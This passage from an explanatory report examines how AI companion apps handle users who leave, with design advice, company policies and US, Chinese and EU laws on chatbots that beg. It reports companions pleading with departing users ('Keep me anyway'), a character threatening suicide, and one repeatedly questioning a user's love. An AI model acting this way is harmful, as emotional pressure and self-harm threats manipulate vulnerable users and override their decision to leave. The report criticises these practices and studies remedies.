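An ethical trial is possible if researchers recruit only people who have already decided to leave. Half could say goodbye to their companion as it is, and half could do so after their companion is given one added instruction, to accept the decision kindly and not ask them to stay. Nobody would lose a companion they wanted to keep or face more pleading than they would have anyway. Over the next few months, the researchers could compare the two groups' distress and sleep, and how many people in each group went back.

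A study would need about 350 people to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, which is three times the effect that two weeks without AI had on loneliness. A company with millions of users could probably recruit that many in a few days, but a university team would find it much harder. This may be one reason the best evidence on how chatbots respond to a breakup still comes from interviews with 16 people.

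## What designers and lawmakers have done about endings

Chen and Hiniker make three design recommendations for companion apps. First, companions should let users leave and show them how to accept a breakup gracefully. An instruction to accept a breakup kindly would be easy to add. Second, companions should match the user's level of intimacy instead of always trying to raise it. Third, they suggest copying healthy human relationships, in which partners have sex only with consent, have lives of their own, and don't end everything they say with a question.

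### Designing a better ending

The advice about intimacy draws on social penetration theory, a 1973 account of how people grow close by noticing how intimate the other person is being and matching it. A companion that did this would not have climbed into a user's bed before they were romantic. Matching would have changed little for Ayrin, who set the pace herself, but it could help at the end of a relationship. If a user wrote less often and less tenderly, the companion's replies would cool too, and the user would have less to lose by the time of the breakup. The risk is that someone who was only busy with exams would feel rejected.

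Nobody seems to have tested these recommendations on people in real AI relationships. The closest test is the plain goodbye in the Harvard experiments, but the people who received it barely knew the chatbot. A kind farewell might also make leaving harder if it goes on too long, as it may have for the Replika user who wavered after a whole farewell conversation.

Ant Design, a set of interface guidelines from the Chinese company Ant Group, recommends that AI products in general end the exchange when a user says something like "stop" or "goodbye", and ask for confirmation only if the user would lose significant progress. By that standard, an app could reasonably ask someone to confirm that they want to delete two years of chats, but shouldn't question someone who is going to bed. The app could state that the deletion is permanent and offer a copy of the chats, without Character.AI's line about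 shared love.

Another option is tapering, in which the companion becomes available for less time each week. This would give people time to find other things to do. The Replika user did something similar on her own when she turned the romance into a friendship before ending it. In November 2025, Character.AI made tapering compulsory for minors before barring them from open-ended chats. It limited them to two hours a day and said it would lower the limit over the following weeks. There seems to be no published evidence on whether that made the loss easier. Tapering could also backfire for people who use an app compulsively, since every session is another chance to change their minds about leaving.

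When a company ends the relationship, it can at least give notice and let people export their chats. People can keep the export as a memento, though it can't bring the old model back. Someone who finds old messages painful may be better off without a copy, which is a good reason to make the export optional.

### What companies have promised

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, has included a section on respecting users' ties to other people since October 2025. The section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even when someone regards ChatGPT as a companion. OpenAI also said that month that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Users whom OpenAI identifies as probably under 18 may get a version of ChatGPT with safeguards against romantic and sexual role-play, according to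 Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools* (2026).

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude can offer emotional support to someone who relies on it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The company's usage policy prohibits erotic chats, including for adults.

Policies like these are meant to stop people from becoming too dependent, but companies often adopt or tighten them after some users have already fallen in love, as the young woman with the Claude companion found. A company could soften the loss by announcing the change in its own name before the persona starts refusing requests, so that users don't have to hear about it from their partner.

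Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly for as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so a retired model could in principle be brought back, though users can't talk to it while it is in storage. Anthropic has also promised developers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, while OpenAI gave people with partners on GPT-4o two weeks.

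### Adults who want a jealous partner

Some adults want a passionate or possessive character, and rules written for the most vulnerable users could spoil a harmless pleasure for everyone else. Ayrin asked ChatGPT for a possessive boyfriend. One man in the Washington study chose Kindroid because it could produce explicit images that Replika and Nomi would not. Companies cater to these tastes. The instructions for Ani, a companion in xAI's Grok app, became public in 2025 and described her as extremely jealous. A company that made all its characters behave like sensible spouses would produce dull fiction, and its customers might move to an app with fewer safeguards.

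A companion app can offer a jealous character and still let users leave easily. A user might enjoy a scene in which a lover blocks the door, and still want the app to stop when asked. People who role-play together often agree on a word that ends the game at once. A companion app could use such a word too, or provide a button outside the story that turns the persona off.

This is harder when the user tries to leave within the story, as Martin did. "I can't do this any more" might be dialogue or a real decision, and a model can't always distinguish the two. It could briefly drop the character and ask whether the user wants to end the scene or the relationship. That would interrupt some good scenes, but it seems better than begging someone to stay when they really want to leave.

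The argument from choice is also weaker for the woman who received the suicide threat, because she didn't know what kind of character she had chosen. A label on user-made characters, such as "possessive, may threaten self-harm", would have let her make an informed choice. It would also have alerted Character.AI to a persona it might not want to publish.

### Whether the law covers a chatbot that begs

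Martin's case is a useful test for these laws. He was an adult who knew Quinn was software, and when he explained he was leaving, Quinn responded with pleas to stay. The table shows how each law would probably apply if he lived in the place it covers. He lives in Denmark, so only the EU rules are likely to help him.

| Law | In force | Who is protected from pleading | Would it cover Martin's case? |
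|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Nobody specifically | No |
| New York, companion law | November 2025 | Nobody specifically | No |
| New York, unsafe features law | From January 2027 | Minors | No |
| Washington and Oregon | From January 2027 | Minors | No |
| China, rules on human-like AI | July 2026 | All users | Probably |
| EU, AI Act and consumer law | Already in force | All users, under general rules | Possibly |

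#### The United States

*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes California's SB 243 as the first comprehensive state effort to regulate companion chatbots for minors. StateScoop reported that an early version would also have required companies to avoid addictive tricks and unpredictable rewards. The final law concentrates on disclosure, suicide and children. Companies must tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled, though Martin already knew that his companion was artificial.

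SB 243 offers more to the woman who received the suicide threat. It requires a company to maintain a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, according to *Companion chatbots*, the California Legislature's analysis of a later bill. A character's threat to kill himself seems to fit that description, and this part of the law covers adults. The company might argue that lawmakers had suicidal users in mind, or that it had a protocol that failed once. People injured by a violation can sue, so a court may eventually have to decide.

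New York's companion law is narrower on this point. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), companies must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts "expressed by a user" and refer that user to a crisis service. That wording doesn't cover a threat from the chatbot. The law also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human, which Martin already knew.

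Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter New York law on 28 October 2026. From 1 January, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars companies from giving minors a companion that makes "emotional appeals", claims human feelings or implies a personal relationship with the user. Each violation can cost up to $25,000. "Keep me anyway" would almost certainly count as an emotional appeal if the reader were 16.

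Washington's new law describes the problem most exactly. The bill text from the Washington State Legislature covers simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, cut down or delete their account, so it applies to breakups as well as everyday goodbyes. But Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots*, a law firm's guide to the enacted version, lists this ban among the protections for minors. Oregon has a similar ban on messages that simulate emotional distress when a minor wants to stop talking. According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), Washington's rules for minors apply when the company knows that the user is a minor, while Oregon's also apply when it has reason to believe so.

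Lawmakers in three states have recognised that a chatbot can use emotion to stop someone from leaving, but they have banned this only for children. Xin Yanyan of Fudan University compared earlier US laws with a draft of China's rules, and described the American approach as leaving intimacy to users' own choices except where suicide or self-harm is involved. That is still broadly true for adults.

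Ordinary consumer law might fill part of the gap. Chen and Hiniker point to the dating company Match Group, which used notifications about supposed admirers to sell subscriptions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained a permanent order that restricted the company's deceptive advertising and made cancelling simpler. A companion chatbot that pleads with a paying customer to stay raises a similar concern, although the customer knows it is artificial. In September 2025 the FTC asked seven chatbot companies about the safety of their companions, but nearly a year later the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action, according to Just Security. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

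#### China

China's final rules require companies to let users of any age leave. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, Article 19 requires companies to provide an easy way out and to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave through a button, a voice command or a keyword. Companies may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. Article 8 also forbids them to induce emotional dependence by excessively catering to users, or to manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests.

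"Keep me anyway" looks like a clear example of continuing the interaction to obstruct an exit, but Martin may not have asked to exit. He hadn't typed a recognised command, which would have settled the question. He was explaining his reasons, and an app that shut down at the first mention of leaving would have cut off a conversation he wanted to have.

Article 13 requires companies to produce calming content when a user shows extreme emotion, so a person who types "goodbye" while distraught is entitled to both a prompt exit and some comfort. The service could probably satisfy both duties by sending one short, calm final message with a helpline number and then stopping.

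The fines are small for a large company. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts them at up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation harms someone's life or health, though regulators can order a company to stop offering the service. The law firm thinks the rules are unlikely to reach providers outside China.

#### The European Union and Apple

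Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The pleas didn't change Martin's decision to leave. A regulator would probably need evidence that similar pleas had kept other people in relationships that harmed them, and the research doesn't yet provide it.

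The older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive may suit his case better. It prohibits aggressive practices that are likely to impair the average consumer's freedom of choice, even if they don't succeed. The European Commission's guidance treats continuing to use a service as a consumer decision. A lawyer could cite the Harvard finding that a plea kept people chatting, although the effect was small. No court seems to have decided whether a fictional character can exert undue influence on a consumer.

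Apple reportedly requires an 18+ rating for companion apps in its App Store. This might prevent some teenagers from starting a relationship with a chatbot, but it doesn't limit what a companion can write to an adult. It also doesn't apply when people use Perchance, where Martin met Quinn, in a web browser.

### When protection causes the breakup

China's rules give people the right to leave an AI companion, but the largest companies responded to the rules by removing companions. Although the ban on virtual partners applies only to minors, ByteDance and Alibaba removed user-made personas from Doubao and Qwen for adults too, with ten days' notice. Lv (2026) reports in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* that both companies cited uncertainty about the rules. According to Just Security, some users had modelled their lost personas on dead relatives or partners.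 Some parents of young children were relieved that the personas were removed.

In response to a rule against emotional dependence, ByteDance directed users of Doubao, its general assistant, to Maoxiang, its dedicated companion app. A companion on Maoxiang kept asking one of Chen and Hiniker's participants whether she really loved him. Maoxiang reportedly has its own review and anti-addiction system, but minors can get around its age checks by registering with an adult's details.

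The rules did little to soften the removals. Article 20 requires companies to give advance notice when they end a service, but it sets no minimum period and lets them publish a notice promptly if they can't give one beforehand. Article 16 does give users the right to copy their chats.

Smaller versions of this could happen in New York in January. The new law bans implied relationships with minors and forbids companions to use personal information that a minor shared more than 12 hours earlier. A 16-year-old's companion could therefore lose their whole shared history overnight. Companies must also verify users' ages, not just ask, before offering the restricted features, so adults who refuse the check may get the children's version and lose their companions. The law doesn't require companies to warn existing users about these changes.

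The distress these laws cause is not always a good reason to reject them. If a companion is encouraging a teenager to hurt himself, nobody should leave it running for another month so that he can say goodbye. Adults in no immediate danger have much less need for a quick cutoff. Lawmakers could set a minimum notice period, require companies to offer an export, and apply new limits on romance to new relationships first. They could also specify what adults may keep, so that companies have less reason to remove everything. A law that only prohibits chatbots from pleading with users who try to leave avoids most of the problem, because companies can comply without ending anyone's relationship.

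### Help after a breakup

Most of the help available to people after an AI breakup was designed for other problems. People in danger of harming themselves can call a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States. Reddit communities offer sympathy from people who have been through something similar, though a forum for people in happy relationships with chatbots may not be the best place for someone trying to stay away from one. Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous, a twelve-step group, holds free online meetings. A therapist can help with grief or loneliness if the client isn't too ashamed to say that the partner they lost was a chatbot.

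In August 2026, TechRadar's *When AI dating goes wrong* reported that EVA AI, which sells AI characters, was hiring an "AI Companionship Therapist" who could charge $200 a session. Such a person might come to understand the problems of AI relationships better than most therapists. But sometimes the best advice will be to stop using the product, and a therapist employed by the company that makes it would have a conflict of interest.

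In a 2019 trial of 143 men with internet or gaming addiction, Klaus Wölfling and colleagues found that 69% of those who received cognitive behavioural therapy were in remission afterwards, compared with 24% of those on a waiting list. The therapy might also help someone who keeps reinstalling a chatbot app, but it is less obviously relevant to someone grieving for a companion that a company deleted.

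Advice that sounds sensible can also make things worse. David Sbarra and colleagues reported in 2013 that writing about their deepest feelings slowed the recovery of some newly separated adults, especially those already brooding over the separation. A therapist might suggest the same exercise to someone like Martin, who kept replaying what had happened. There seems to be no published trial of any treatment for people who have lost an AI partner, so for now therapists have to judge whether a client needs help with grief, compulsive use, or both.
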